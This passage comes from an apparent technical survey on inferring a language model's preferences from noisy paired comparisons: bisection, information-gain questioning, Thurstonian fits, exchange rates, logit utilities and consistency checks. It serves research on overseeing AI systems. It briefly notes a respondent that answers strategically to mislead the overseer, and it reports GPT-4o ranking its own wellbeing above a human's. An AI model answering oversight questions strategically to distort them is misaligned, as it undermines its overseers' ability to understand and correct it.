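is the entropy of the error, a measure of how unpredictable it is. With 10% errors, $H(p)$ is 0.47, so each answer gives at most 0.53 bits. Ten bits then take about 19 answers at best. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) compares this kind of search to sending a message over an unreliable line. The hidden value is the message, each answer is one digit, and the line flips digits with probability $p$. Search methods exist that approach the limit when the number of possible values is large.

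Nineteen is a minimum, and being confident in the result costs more. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives a lower bound with an additional term for the acceptable probability of error, $\delta$. Leaving out corrections that vanish when the number of positions $n$ is large, the average number of answers is at least

$$(1-\delta)\frac{\log_2 n}{1-H(p)} + \frac{2\log_2(1/\delta)}{(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

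Finding the right one of 1,024 positions with 99% confidence takes about 24 comparisons if 10% of the answers are wrong. An overseer could also reach 99% confidence by asking each of the ten questions in a binary search nine times and taking the majority answer, but that would take 90 comparisons.

Majority voting is inefficient because it collects as many answers to easy questions as to hard ones and never revisits a decision. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes a better method, which Horstein devised for communication over a noisy channel. The overseer keeps a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the hidden value given the answers so far, and always asks whether the value is above or below its median.

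Suppose the agent's first answer indicates an angle above 45 degrees. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the overseer should assign 90% probability to angles above 45 degrees and 10% to angles below. The median is now 65 degrees, so the next dividing line goes there instead of at 67.5, the midpoint of the upper half. If the agent then indicates an angle below 65 degrees, the probability that its first answer was wrong rises from 10% to 18%. Further answers can raise this probability until the method returns to the lower half of the range. According to the same paper, the expected distance between the estimate and the true value shrinks exponentially with the number of questions.

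Errors may also be more common in one direction. Suppose a language model replies "A" 80% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is better. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) extends the analogy with an unreliable line to cases like this. Each reply gives at most about 0.035 bits, so ten bits would take at least 286 replies. Swapping the order of the options keeps the bias from distorting the estimate but doesn't restore the lost information.

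Assuming a constant error rate is optimistic. Under Bradley–Terry, errors become more frequent as the two scores get closer, and bisection brings them closer by design. The overseer can compensate by offering plans whose ratings differ more. With weights of 1 and 3, keeping errors to 10% requires plans about 8 points apart when the arrow is 5 degrees from the dividing line, and about 400 points apart when it is 0.1 degrees away. If the ratings only go up to 10, the overseer will have to repeat the questions for the last few halvings many times.

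### Hidden states with many dimensions

Bisection works for one angle, but a hidden state may consist of many continuous numbers. Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, use the same ideal-point model but try to find the point itself rather than a ranking. They assume the point lies within a distance $R$ of a known centre and want an estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the truth.

If the overseer fixes all the questions in advance, guaranteeing this accuracy takes at least

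$$\frac{2}{e} \cdot \frac{dR}{\varepsilon}$$

answers, even without noise. For ten dimensions and an error of at most 1% of $R$, that is 736. The reason is geometric. A limited number of hyperplanes can cut the ball into only so many cells, so at least one cell must remain large, and the ideal point might be there.

In the adaptive method, the overseer asks enough questions to find the point to within $R/2$, moves the centre to that estimate, and repeats in a region half as wide. The number of answers grows as $d \log d \cdot \log(R/\varepsilon)$. Doubling the accuracy adds one round, whereas it doubles the total number of questions when they are fixed in advance.

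The method tolerates some wrong answers. In simulations with fixed questions, Massimino and Davenport located a point in five dimensions from 1,000 comparisons. In one version, an adversary reversed the answers that should have been the most clear-cut, and the estimates worsened rapidly once it reversed more than about 17% of them. That version is relevant to an overseer whose respondent might answer strategically, since such a respondent would not give false answers at random.

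Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, give a bound that applies to every strategy, adaptive or not. Here $\varepsilon$ measures the size of the posterior and not the distance from the truth. Let $\Sigma$ be the posterior's covariance matrix, which records how uncertain the overseer is in each direction. The overseer stops when $|\Sigma|^{1/d}$ falls below $\varepsilon$. If the uncertainty is the same in all directions, $\varepsilon$ is the square of the standard deviation. For a point that could initially be anywhere in a cube with sides of length 1, the expected number of answers is at least

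$$\frac{d}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{2\pi e\,\varepsilon}.$$

The bound grows as $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$. A standard deviation of 0.01 corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, for which the bound is 19 answers in four dimensions and about 18,800 in 4,096 dimensions, the size of the activation vector at each layer in some mid-sized language models. Halving the standard deviation there would take at least 4,096 more answers. If 10% of answers are randomly wrong, the bound rises from 18,800 to about 35,000.

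These figures are optimistic for two reasons. First, Canal and colleagues guarantee this rate of growth only for noise-free answers. With noise, their upper bound has an additional term that grows as $d^2$. Their lower bound has no term for noise, but they suspect that a better analysis would add one, because noisier answers should limit any strategy. Second, a small posterior can still give an inaccurate estimate. In two dimensions, a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other gives the same $\varepsilon$ as 0.01 in both, but the first estimate could be badly wrong.

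### Choosing the next question

In many dimensions there is no single median to ask about, and the overseer needs a way to compare possible questions. The usual procedure starts with a prior distribution over hidden states and a model of the noise. Canal and colleagues use

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k\left(\|w - B\|^2 - \|w - A\|^2\right)}},$$

where $w$ is the ideal point, A and B are the positions of the two items, and a larger $k$ means more reliable answers. The overseer then repeats four steps:

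1. Draw a sample of hidden states from the current posterior.
2. For each candidate pair, use the sample to estimate how much information its answer would give.
3. Ask about the pair with the highest estimate.
4. Multiply the probability of each hidden state by the probability that it would have produced the answer, and rescale so that the total is 1.

The estimate for a pair has a simple form. Let $p_w$ be the chance that the respondent chooses A if the hidden state is $w$, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average of $p_w$ over the posterior. The expected information is

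$$H(\bar{p}) - \text{average of } H(p_w).$$

The first term is the overseer's uncertainty about the reply. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the overseer knew the hidden state, and it comes entirely from noise in the reply.

Suppose the overseer has narrowed the delivery agent's weights to two equally likely possibilities: 1 for speed and 3 for safety, or 3 for speed and 1 for safety. The table compares four questions under the Bradley–Terry model. Each plan is written as its speed rating followed by its safety rating, and the percentages are the probability that the agent chooses the plan on the left.

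| Plans | If weights are 1 and 3 | If weights are 3 and 1 | Overall | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2.1) or (2.1, 2) | 55% | 45% | 50% | 0.007 bits |
| (3, 1) or (1, 3) | 2% | 98% | 50% | 0.87 bits |
| (4, 1) or (1, 2) | 50% | over 99.9% | 75% | 0.31 bits |
| (3, 3) or (1, 1) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0 bits |

The overseer is equally unsure how the agent will answer the questions in the top two rows, but the second question is more than a hundred times as informative as the first. The plans in the top row are nearly identical, so the reply is close to a coin flip whatever the weights are. Even the question in the third row, whose answer is easier to predict, gives over 40 times as much information as the first. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby and colleagues (2011) describe the rule as a search for the question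 on which the remaining hypotheses disagree most, and call it Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD).

Volume removal, another rule for choosing questions, picks the one whose answer should eliminate as much of the space of hidden states as possible. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), each participant compared pairs of robot trajectories, answering 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain, in random order. Volume removal produced several pairs that participants could not tell apart. Participants also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from the information-gain questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found that learning was faster with information gain in every setting, partly because people gave fewer wrong answers early on. Indistinguishable options are likely to be a problem for language models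 too, since position bias is most likely to decide a forced choice when the model cannot tell the options apart.

The main drawback of information gain is the computation it requires. Ten thousand items form about 50 million pairs, so a sample of 1,000 hidden states would require 50 billion predictions before each question. Canal and colleagues propose two rules that need less computation. The first selects a pair that the respondent is equally likely to answer either way, and whose dividing hyperplane cuts across the direction in which the posterior is widest. The width requirement excludes pairs of nearly identical items, whose answers are too noisy to distinguish between hypotheses. This rule is easier to analyse, but it still needs a prediction for every pair and every sampled hidden state.

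The second rule reduces the computation by choosing a hyperplane that passes close to the posterior's mean, again across its widest direction. The overseer calculates the mean and covariance once, then does a short calculation for each pair. A cut through the mean may not divide the probability equally, but for the posteriors in this model it always leaves at least about 37% on each side. When the posterior is wide compared with the noise, the answer therefore gives at least 0.95 bits, and little information is lost. Mazeika and colleagues also used an adaptive rule to choose pairs from their 500 outcomes.

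Canal and colleagues tested these rules on a four-dimensional map of 10,000 foods, using simulated people who each answered 80 questions. The two rules that need less computation did about as well as full information gain, and all three were clearly better than random questions at finding the ideal point and at ranking foods. All three kept this advantage when the simulated noise was normal but the algorithm assumed it was logistic, although every method became less accurate.

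Surprisingly, random questions did better than adaptive methods based on the work of Jamieson and Nowak and of Massimino and Davenport. The random questions were paired with a posterior that allowed for noisy answers, while the older adaptive methods chose questions as if every answer were correct. The comparison is slightly unfair to Jamieson and Nowak, whose algorithm produces a ranking, so Canal and colleagues had to add a step to estimate a point. Still, an overseer who has time to build either a good noise model or an adaptive method for choosing questions, but not both, should probably start with the noise model.

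### Predicting answers without finding the weights

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) prove in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* that held-out accuracy can be a misleading guide to when to stop asking questions. Like the delivery agent, the agent they study scores options by a weighted sum of known features. They distinguish between predicting its choices and recovering its weights. They first assume that the overseer learns passively, from pairs the overseer does not choose.

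Without noise, predicting choices is easy. To get at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of future answers wrong with probability $1 - \delta$, the overseer needs a number of answers that grows only as

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(m + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of features. This works for any source, provided that the future pairs come from the same one.

Recovering the weights from the same data may be impossible. Suppose that in every pair one plan is both faster and safer, such as (3, 2) against (1, 1). An agent with positive weights always chooses the better plan, so even a million answers contain no information about the weights. If the agent's weights are 1 and 3, a model with weights of 1 and 5 would predict all of these answers correctly, but it would be wrong about plan C against plan D, where the agent chooses C. Testing the model on held-out pairs from the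 same source would never reveal the mistake.

Noise makes prediction harder because most of the pairs supplied might be near-ties. If the agent chooses the better plan only 51% of the time, the overseer must repeat the question nearly 7,000 times for a 95% chance that the majority answer is right. At 50.1%, it takes almost 700,000 repeats. Ge and colleagues show that the number of answers needed can grow exponentially as the overseer demands greater accuracy. Prediction becomes feasible if the pairs are spread out enough to make near-ties rare. This holds for both Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian noise.

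Noise of a known kind can help recover the weights, just as it reveals the size of utility differences. Under Bradley–Terry, an agent with a weight of 1 on speed and 3 on safety chooses (2, 1) over (1, 1) 73% of the time, which implies the speed weight of 1. It chooses (1, 2) over (1, 1) 95% of the time, which implies the safety weight of 3. The answers that were useless without noise now reveal both weights, if the pairs vary enough to separate the features.

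Active querying can recover the weights even without noise. Ge and colleagues' algorithm bisects the set of possible weights along one axis at a time, constructing a pair of options for each cut. For $m$ features whose weights sum to 1, it needs on the order of $m \log(\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon)$ answers to find the weights to within a distance $\varepsilon$. For ten features and an error of 0.01, this means about eight cuts on each of nine axes, or about 72 answers.

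Ge and colleagues handle noise by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. They call this efficient because the number of repeats grows polynomially, but it can still be enormous. For ten features, an error of 0.01 and standard Bradley–Terry noise, the formula in their proof gives about 40 million repeats per question. This is partly because they restrict utilities to between 0 and 1, so the noise is larger than any possible difference in utility. Fitting all the answers together would take far fewer, but the example shows that noisy answers can require many queries even when the questions can be chosen.

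An overseer who needs only predictions should choose questions differently, because BALD also selects questions about parameters that don't affect the predictions, as *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out. Ellis and colleagues set out to fix the same weakness for reward functions.

### Assumptions that fail for a learned agent

Most of these methods start with a known set of features or a map of the outcomes, and making one for a language model can take a lot of work. Canal and colleagues built their map of foods from 958,479 human judgments of food similarity. They report results after 80 questions, a count that excludes those judgments. The map also has to reflect what the respondent cares about. Jamieson and Nowak tested a version of their algorithm on 100 audio recordings, using human similarity judgments. A two-dimensional map fitted to those judgments still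 got 23% of the comparisons wrong. Their algorithm needed only about 15% of the comparisons, but got 31% wrong. A map based on human judgments could fit an AI system even less well.

Besides a map, Ge and colleagues' algorithm requires the overseer to be able to construct two options that differ by a chosen amount on every feature. This is simple for delivery plans with numerical ratings but much harder for written descriptions of states of the world, where changing one detail may change several others. The results cover only utilities that are weighted sums of features, and Ge and colleagues leave utilities computed by a neural network to future work.

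The number of dimensions is also unknown in advance and may not be small. If a model's preferences depend on only ten features, a few hundred good questions could be enough. Without a map, the overseer can still rank the outcomes directly, but only if the list is short. This is more practical with language models than with people; Autenrieth, for example, collected 102,960 answers from GPT-5.1. But 20 yes-or-no details allow about a million different outcomes, and ranking them all would take more than 19 million answers.

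The assumption of independent noise is the easiest to violate without noticing. If the overseer assumes that 10% of answers are wrong at random, three identical replies to the same question give odds of 729 to 1 that they are right. But a model that always outputs its top-scoring token may repeat the same mistake each time, in which case the odds are still 9 to 1. Jamieson and Nowak call such errors persistent. If errors are persistent and two rankings differ only in the answer to one question, repeating that question cannot settle which ranking is right.

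To decide between A and B, the algorithm compares each with a third outcome, C. If the respondent prefers A to C and C to B, that counts as a vote for A. Repeating this with many different outcomes as C gives a majority that a single persistent error cannot overturn. The method yields little evidence when A and B are so close that few outcomes lie between them. It also assumes that errors on different questions are unrelated, which may not hold for a language model either. If a word in A's description biases the model towards A, it will skew every comparison involving A in the same direction. The overseer would have to reword the description to detect this.

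## Fitting a utility scale to a language model's choices

An overseer who has no map of the outcomes can give each outcome its own utility and fit all the utilities to the answers. Mazeika and colleagues did this for their 500 outcomes, and much later work on language models' preferences follows or adapts their protocol.

### The protocol

1. Write the outcomes. Each is a short sentence, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%".
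2. Put two outcomes in a prompt that calls them observations about the state of the world, and ask which implied state the language model would prefer.
3. Collect ten replies with the outcomes in one order and ten in the other. Record the share of the 20 that favours each outcome.
4. Do this for 500 random pairs, with each outcome in two of them, and fit a Thurstonian model that has a mean and a variance for every outcome.
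5. Pick up to 500 new pairs whose fitted means are close together and whose outcomes have appeared in few pairs so far. Collect replies and refit.
6. Repeat the previous step until the data cover about $2N \log_2 N$ pairs, where $N$ is the number of outcomes.
7. Measure held-out accuracy on randomly selected pairs.

For 500 outcomes, the formula gives 8,965 pairs, only 7% of all possible pairs. At 20 replies per pair, this still requires about 179,000 replies per language model.

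The rule in step 5 is a substitute for information gain that takes less computation. It uses the 10% of unasked pairs with the closest means and the 20% whose outcomes have appeared least. When the means are close, the answer is hard to predict, but it may still carry little information, as with the two nearly identical delivery plans. Counting appearances helps because an outcome with few comparisons probably has an uncertain utility. Mazeika and colleagues report that the rule gives higher accuracy than choosing pairs at random for the same number of queries.

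The test pairs have to be random because step 5 favours near-ties, which are hard for any fitted model to predict. Random pairs have the opposite bias, because many of them compare very different outcomes, such as a kayak and an asteroid strike, and are easy to predict.

Other researchers have varied the procedure. With only 144 scenarios, Autenrieth could ask about every pair and needed no rule for selecting them. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compared each of 500 items with five partners in each of five rounds, for a total of 12,500 comparisons. It used the probabilities of the answer tokens instead of sampled replies, and gave every item the same variance.

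### A fit with three outcomes

Suppose a language model has given the following replies about receiving a coffee mug, a kayak or a horse. The counts are invented.

| Choice | Replies | Share | $z$, where $\Phi(z)$ equals the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak over mug | 17 of 20 | 85% | 1.04 |
| Horse over kayak | 14 of 20 | 70% | 0.52 |
| Horse over mug | 18 of 20 | 90% | 1.28 |

If every outcome has a spread of 1, the gap between two utilities is $\sqrt{2}\,z$. The first two rows put the kayak 1.47 above the mug and the horse 0.74 above the kayak, so the horse should be 2.21 above the mug, but the third row gives only 1.81. No three utilities reproduce all three shares exactly, so the fit can only approximate them.

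The usual compromise is the set of utilities that makes the replies most likely. If $k$ of the 20 replies favour the first outcome in a pair and the utilities imply a probability $P$ for that choice, the fitting program maximises

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left[k \ln P + (20-k)\ln(1-P)\right].$$

It starts from arbitrary utilities and adjusts them until the sum stops rising. With the mug fixed at 0, the kayak's utility is 1.34 and the horse's is 1.98. These utilities predict shares of 83%, 68% and 92%, each within half a reply of the observed count.

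Mazeika and colleagues also estimate a variance for each outcome, but three outcomes are too few to determine these variances. For example, the second and third rows of the next table both reproduce the invented shares exactly.

| Spreads | Mug | Kayak | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 0 | 1.34 | 1.98 |
| Horse 1.66, others 1 | 0 | 1.47 | 2.48 |
| Mug 2.86, others 1 | 0 | 3.14 | 3.88 |

The outcomes are in the same order in every row, but their spacing differs. The step from mug to kayak is 1.4 times the step from kayak to horse in the second row and 4.2 times in the third. With $n$ outcomes there are $2n-2$ unknowns, since the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, and at most $n(n-1)/2$ shares. Shares can therefore outnumber unknowns only with five or more outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues had many more shares (8,965) than unknowns (998), though each share came from only 20 replies.

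### What the fits showed

Mazeika and colleagues applied the protocol to 18 open-weight and five proprietary language models. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of held-out choices. Utilities fitted to a program that answered "A" or "B" at random predicted 50.3%. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that they used as the measure of scale.

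They also report that preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. This can't be true of every large model they tested, because they give GPT-4o's log probability of a cycle as −1.61. That is about 2.5% if the logarithm is base 10, and more if it is base 2 or e.

An accuracy of 92% is good evidence that one ranking accounts for most of GPT-4o's answers to this prompt. But the test reduces each predicted and observed share to a preference for one outcome or the other, so it gives only weak evidence about spacing. All three fits in the mug example would get the same score.

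The experiments with lotteries are a better test of spacing. Mazeika and colleagues had language models compare lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with other outcomes. They fitted a utility to each lottery and compared it with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in models with higher MMLU scores. The same trend appeared when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 with the average over individual candidates. Utility differences inferred from noisy choices and from lotteries therefore agree better in more capable models, though this trend doesn't show that the agreement is close in any one model.

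Mazeika and colleagues then looked for the utilities inside the network. They fed a model each outcome by itself, recorded the activations $h(o)$ at one layer, and trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those activations:

$$\mu(o) = w \cdot h(o) + c.$$

A similar weighted sum gave the variance. The researchers fitted the weights to the same choices as before, so the probe had to compute each outcome's utility from the activations instead of fitting it as a free number. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model, the probe's accuracy was near chance even at the best layer. In the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, it approached the accuracy of the freely fitted utilities.

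This result is some evidence that the utilities are more than a summary of the replies, because the information is present before the model sees the alternative. But a probe can find information that the network does not use when it chooses. A large model may also represent how much people in general would like an outcome, and a probe could detect that instead of what the model itself is disposed to pursue. A stronger test would be to change the activations and see whether the choices change. A probe is still useful because, unlike a list of 500 fitted numbers, it can assign a utility to an outcome that nobody has asked about.

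### Exchange rates

The most widely quoted results from this work are exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. To compute them, Mazeika and colleagues wrote outcomes that specify $N$ units of some good $X$, fitted their utilities in the usual way, and drew a curve through them:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

With this curve, every doubling adds the same amount of utility, so going from 10 lives to 20 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. An amount $N_X$ of one good is equivalent to an amount $N_Y$ of another when the two curves have the same height, which means

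$$\ln N_X = \frac{a_Y \ln N_Y + b_Y - b_X}{a_X}.$$

If both curves have the same slope $a$, the exchange rate is $e^{(b_Y - b_X)/a}$ for any amounts. The arbitrary zero point and unit cancel, but the slope remains and has a very large effect on the rate. In the following invented cases, every outcome has a spread of 1.

| Slope $a$ | Utility gap at equal amounts | How often the model chooses Y at equal amounts | Units of X per unit of Y |
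|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 95% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 79% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 56% | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 56% | 100 |

In the third row, the model chooses Y in only about 11 replies out of 20. The exchange rate is still ten to one because the number of units barely affects the model's choices. The reported rate can therefore reflect weak sensitivity to quantity as much as a bias between groups.

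Fitting errors also change the exchange rate more when the curve is flat. Mazeika and colleagues discarded a good if the mean squared error of its curve exceeded 0.05, which allows a typical error of 0.22. If their utilities are on a scale like the one in the table, an error of that size would change the exchange rate by a factor of 1.6 at a slope of 0.5, and by a factor of 9 at a slope of 0.1. Fitting the curve to several quantities averages out some of this error, but only if the true curve is logarithmic.

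Extrapolation is also a problem. If the questions about X stop at 500 people, and the formula equates 10 people in group Y with 1,000 in group X, the result depends on a part of the curve that nobody has tested. When the slopes differ, even the direction of a preference depends on the amount. Suppose saving $N$ people has utility $0.5 \ln N$ in country X and $0.4 \ln N + 0.5$ in country Y. One person in Y is then worth 2.7 in X, but 1,000 people in Y are worth only 683 in X. The axis on the chart of exchange rates between the wellbeing of named individuals, measured in years of healthy life, runs from 0.00001 to 1,000. At the lower end, one year for one person would correspond to 100,000 years for another.

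By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Because these results come from fitted curves, an overseer who wants to rely on one should test it directly. For example, if GPT-4o values ten American lives the same as one Japanese life, it should pick each option equally often when asked to choose between them.

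Such a test would not show what the preference is about. The model has to choose which state of the world it would prefer, and Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that each model can make its own background assumptions. A model that assumes a cure for cancer already exists, for example, may place little value on the announcement of one. Assumptions about a country's hospitals could similarly affect an exchange rate between lives.

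### Results from newer models

Mazeika and colleagues published these results in February 2025. They tested models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, which developers have since replaced several times. Later work suggests that the fitting step still works. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted Thurstonian utilities for 28 combinations of model and subject area, and each fit predicted more than 85% of held-out choices.

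Evidence about what newer models value is less systematic. In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, the blogger Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models and found only one, Grok 4 Fast, that was roughly even-handed across race and sex. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models ranked countries differently in different deployment contexts, which is a reason to doubt that a model has a single set of exchange rates.

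The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, among others. It ranks people, companies and countries by each model's answers to questions such as which of two people it trusts more to do the right thing. The procedure is simpler than the 2025 one. Each model compares every pair once in each order and gives a brief reason before it chooses. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the wins into chess-style ratings, in which a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one that the model chooses the higher-rated option.

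Those odds should not be taken literally, because there is only one reply per order. Perfectly consistent answers would imply infinite gaps, so the size of the gaps depends on how often the model contradicts itself, and the ranking is more trustworthy than the spacing. The questions also don't vary amounts, so they can't yield exchange rates like the 2025 ones.

### Reading utilities from the logits

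Twenty replies often can't distinguish a model that chooses A 99% of the time from one that does so 99.99% of the time, because the first has an 82% chance of giving the same reply all 20 times. An overseer who can see the logits can calculate the share instead of estimating it. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that language models sample tokens exactly as a random utility model does. Adding independent Gumbel noise to every logit and picking the largest total gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. If the only possible tokens are "A" and "B", the result is the Bradley–Terry model, with the logits as scores and $1/\tau$ in place of the consistency parameter $\beta$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls the amount of noise. Economists fit the same model, under the name conditional logit, to human choices, but they have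 to infer the scores that an overseer can read directly from a language model. At a temperature of 1, the shares of 99% and 99.99% correspond to logit gaps of 4.6 and 9.2.

The same would be true of a network with random weights, so it is not evidence that a model has preferences. To infer preferences from logits, Buchanan and Foster assume that each logit equals a utility times a constant $\kappa$, plus a term that is the same for every token in the prompt. Knowing the temperature determines the sampling noise, but $\kappa$ remains unknown. If one wording makes the model more emphatic than another, $\kappa$ changes and the utilities from the two prompts are not comparable.

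Buchanan and Foster had twelve language models choose between investments, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. In one example, the options were a 5% return with a 10% standard deviation and a 12% return with a 20% standard deviation. In the standard model of such choices, the utility of an investment is its expected return minus $\rho/2$ times its variance, where $\rho$ measures risk aversion. An investor with $\rho = 4.7$ would be indifferent between these two options, and one with a higher $\rho$ would prefer the safer one. All twelve language models were risk averse, though the degree varied by developer. They also ranked investments consistently, but changing an option's position or adding an irrelevant alternative could alter the strength of a preference.

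Researchers fine-tuned an open-weight model to show specific levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched those targets. Few such tests have a known right answer. But a preference trained into a model using the assumed utility function may be easier to recover than one acquired in ordinary training.

Buchanan and Foster could not see the logits of proprietary models, so they sampled repeatedly from those models instead. Both methods measure the model's immediate, one-token response. Many current models reason at length before answering, and the logits after a bare prompt may not predict the choice they would make after reasoning.

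### Separating costs from beliefs

A doctor's decision to treat a patient doesn't reveal whether the doctor thinks disease is likely, or thinks it unlikely but dreads missing a case. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues address this problem by collecting both a language model's probabilities for the unknown facts and its decisions, then fitting the cost function that best explains the decisions given the probabilities.

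Here is a simple version with invented numbers. Suppose that failing to treat a sick patient has cost $c_1$ and treating a healthy one has cost $c_2$. A model that puts the probability of disease at $p$ minimises its expected cost by treating when

$$p\,c_1 > (1-p)\,c_2.$$

If a language model starts to recommend treatment when its stated probability of disease reaches 20%, it treats a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. This calculation assumes that the model bases its decision on the probability it states. If its stated probability is 20% but it acts on a probability of 10%, the true ratio is nine.

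Yamin and colleagues applied the method to several language models in four areas of medical diagnosis. Many of the models were somewhat coherent, meaning that a single cost function explained a fair part of their decisions. They were much less reliable at describing that cost function or adopting one a user specified.

### Fitting preferences and errors together

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's goals from its mistakes. In practice researchers assume a limited list of possible mistakes and estimate them along with the preferences. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, do this for games in which an agent's own payoff $X$, its partner's payoff $Y$ and an environmental outcome $E$ can conflict. Up to a fixed factor, the utility is

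$$U = \theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\right] - \theta_{eq}|X - Y| + \theta_{env}E.$$

The parameter $\theta_a$ measures altruism, and the other three are weights on money, equality and the environment. The absolute values of those three weights must sum to 1, which fixes a scale that can't be estimated separately from $\beta$ using choices.

Besides $\beta$, the model of errors has four parameters. They are a discount factor, the probability $\omega$ that the agent looks only one round ahead, a tendency to repeat its last action, and the probability $\epsilon$ of a lapse, in which it acts at random. In each round the agent chooses a number from 0 to 10, so the probability of an action $a$ is

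$$P(a) = (1-\epsilon)\left[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a) + \omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a)\right] + \frac{\epsilon}{11},$$

where $p_{\text{full}}$ and $p_{\text{one}}$ are the choice probabilities with full and one-round planning.

An invented example from one of the games, a public goods game, shows why the errors matter. Each token an agent contributes returns 0.6 to the agent and 0.8 to its partner. In a single round, ignoring equality and the environment, contributing a token leaves the agent 0.4 worse off and is worthwhile only if $\theta_a$ exceeds one-third. If there is a second round and the partner copies the agent's last move, contributing in the first round also brings the agent 0.8 a round later. A selfish agent would then contribute too if it planned ahead and its discount factor was above 0.5. It would refuse in the last round, when the partner can no longer respond, and observing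 that refusal would distinguish it from an agent that contributes because its $\theta_a$ exceeds one-third.

Abels and colleagues created this kind of variation with 500 scenarios per game, lasting from one to five rounds. They repeated 100 of the scenarios ten times to measure the noise. They also stated the partner's rule in the prompt, so that the language model's mistaken beliefs about its partner would not look like preferences. They used Bayesian sampling to find combinations of parameters that fit the choices. When selfishness and short-sightedness explain the data equally well, the sample contains both, so the overseer can see that the data don't distinguish between them.

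The subjects were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, instructed to adopt various priorities. The recovered weights broadly matched the instructions, although the match varied by game and by model. Estimating errors together with preferences also predicted held-out choices better than assuming optimal play. That improvement doesn't prove that the method separates errors from preferences correctly. A kind of mistake that the method doesn't include would still distort the estimated preferences, and outside an experiment an overseer will rarely know what the language model believes about the other players.

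### Borrowing models from economics

Economists have long estimated concern for fairness from allocation games, in which one player divides money between itself and another. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, fitted a standard model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt to language models' divisions. If the chooser receives $x$ and the other player $y$, its utility is

$$U = x - \alpha \max(y - x, 0) - g \max(x - y, 0),$$

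where $\alpha$ measures dislike of being behind and $g$ dislike of being ahead.

Suppose the chooser has $10 to divide. Giving away a dollar while it is ahead costs it $1 and narrows the gap by $2, so it will split the money equally if $g$ is above 0.5 and keep everything if $g$ is below 0.5. An equal split therefore shows only that $g$ is at least 0.5. To find $g$ more precisely, the overseer can use bisection again, this time varying the price of giving instead of an angle. If each dollar given becomes $3 for the recipient, for example, the threshold falls to 0.25.

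Most of the language models that Cook and colleagues tested favoured equal splits, and their estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than is typical in experiments with people. But the estimates depended on the prompt. Wording that hid the social context made the models more likely to maximise their own payoff. Cook and colleagues also estimated patience from simulated job searches, in which an agent can turn down an offer in the hope of a better one later. A consistent discount factor explained those choices less well, and the preferences were more fragile.

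Two parameters are much easier to estimate than 500 utilities, and they can be compared with results from human experiments. However, this approach makes a strong assumption about the form of the utility function. A language model that splits money equally because it recognises a famous experiment would receive a high value of $g$ even if it had no general dislike of inequality.

| Method | Data it requires | Where it suits best |
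|---|---|---|
| Thurstonian fit, as in Mazeika and colleagues | Many repeated forced choices | Varied outcomes with no features in common |
| Conditional logit, as in Buchanan and Foster | Logits, or repeated choices if they are hidden | Options with numerical attributes and immediate answers |
| Cost function, as in Yamin and colleagues | Stated probabilities and decisions | Decisions where one kind of error is worse than another |
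| Joint fit, as in Abels and colleagues | Actions in many varied, partly repeated scenarios | Multi-step tasks where poor planning could look like a preference |
| Allocation games, as in Cook and colleagues | Divisions of money at different prices | A specific trait that economists have already measured in people |

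## Checking whether one stable ranking lies behind the answers

All these fitting methods assume that a language model's answers come from one set of preferences plus noise. An overseer can test this assumption with six checks, listed roughly from least to most effort.

| Check | What a failure looks like in the data |
|---|---|
| Swap the order of the options | The model gives the same letter in both orders |
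| Reword the question | Utilities from two wordings correlate weakly, or close pairs reverse |
| Change the labels or answer format | Choices follow a label, or score gaps change when the model may answer freely |
| Count cycles | There are more cycles than noise would produce, or most run in one direction |
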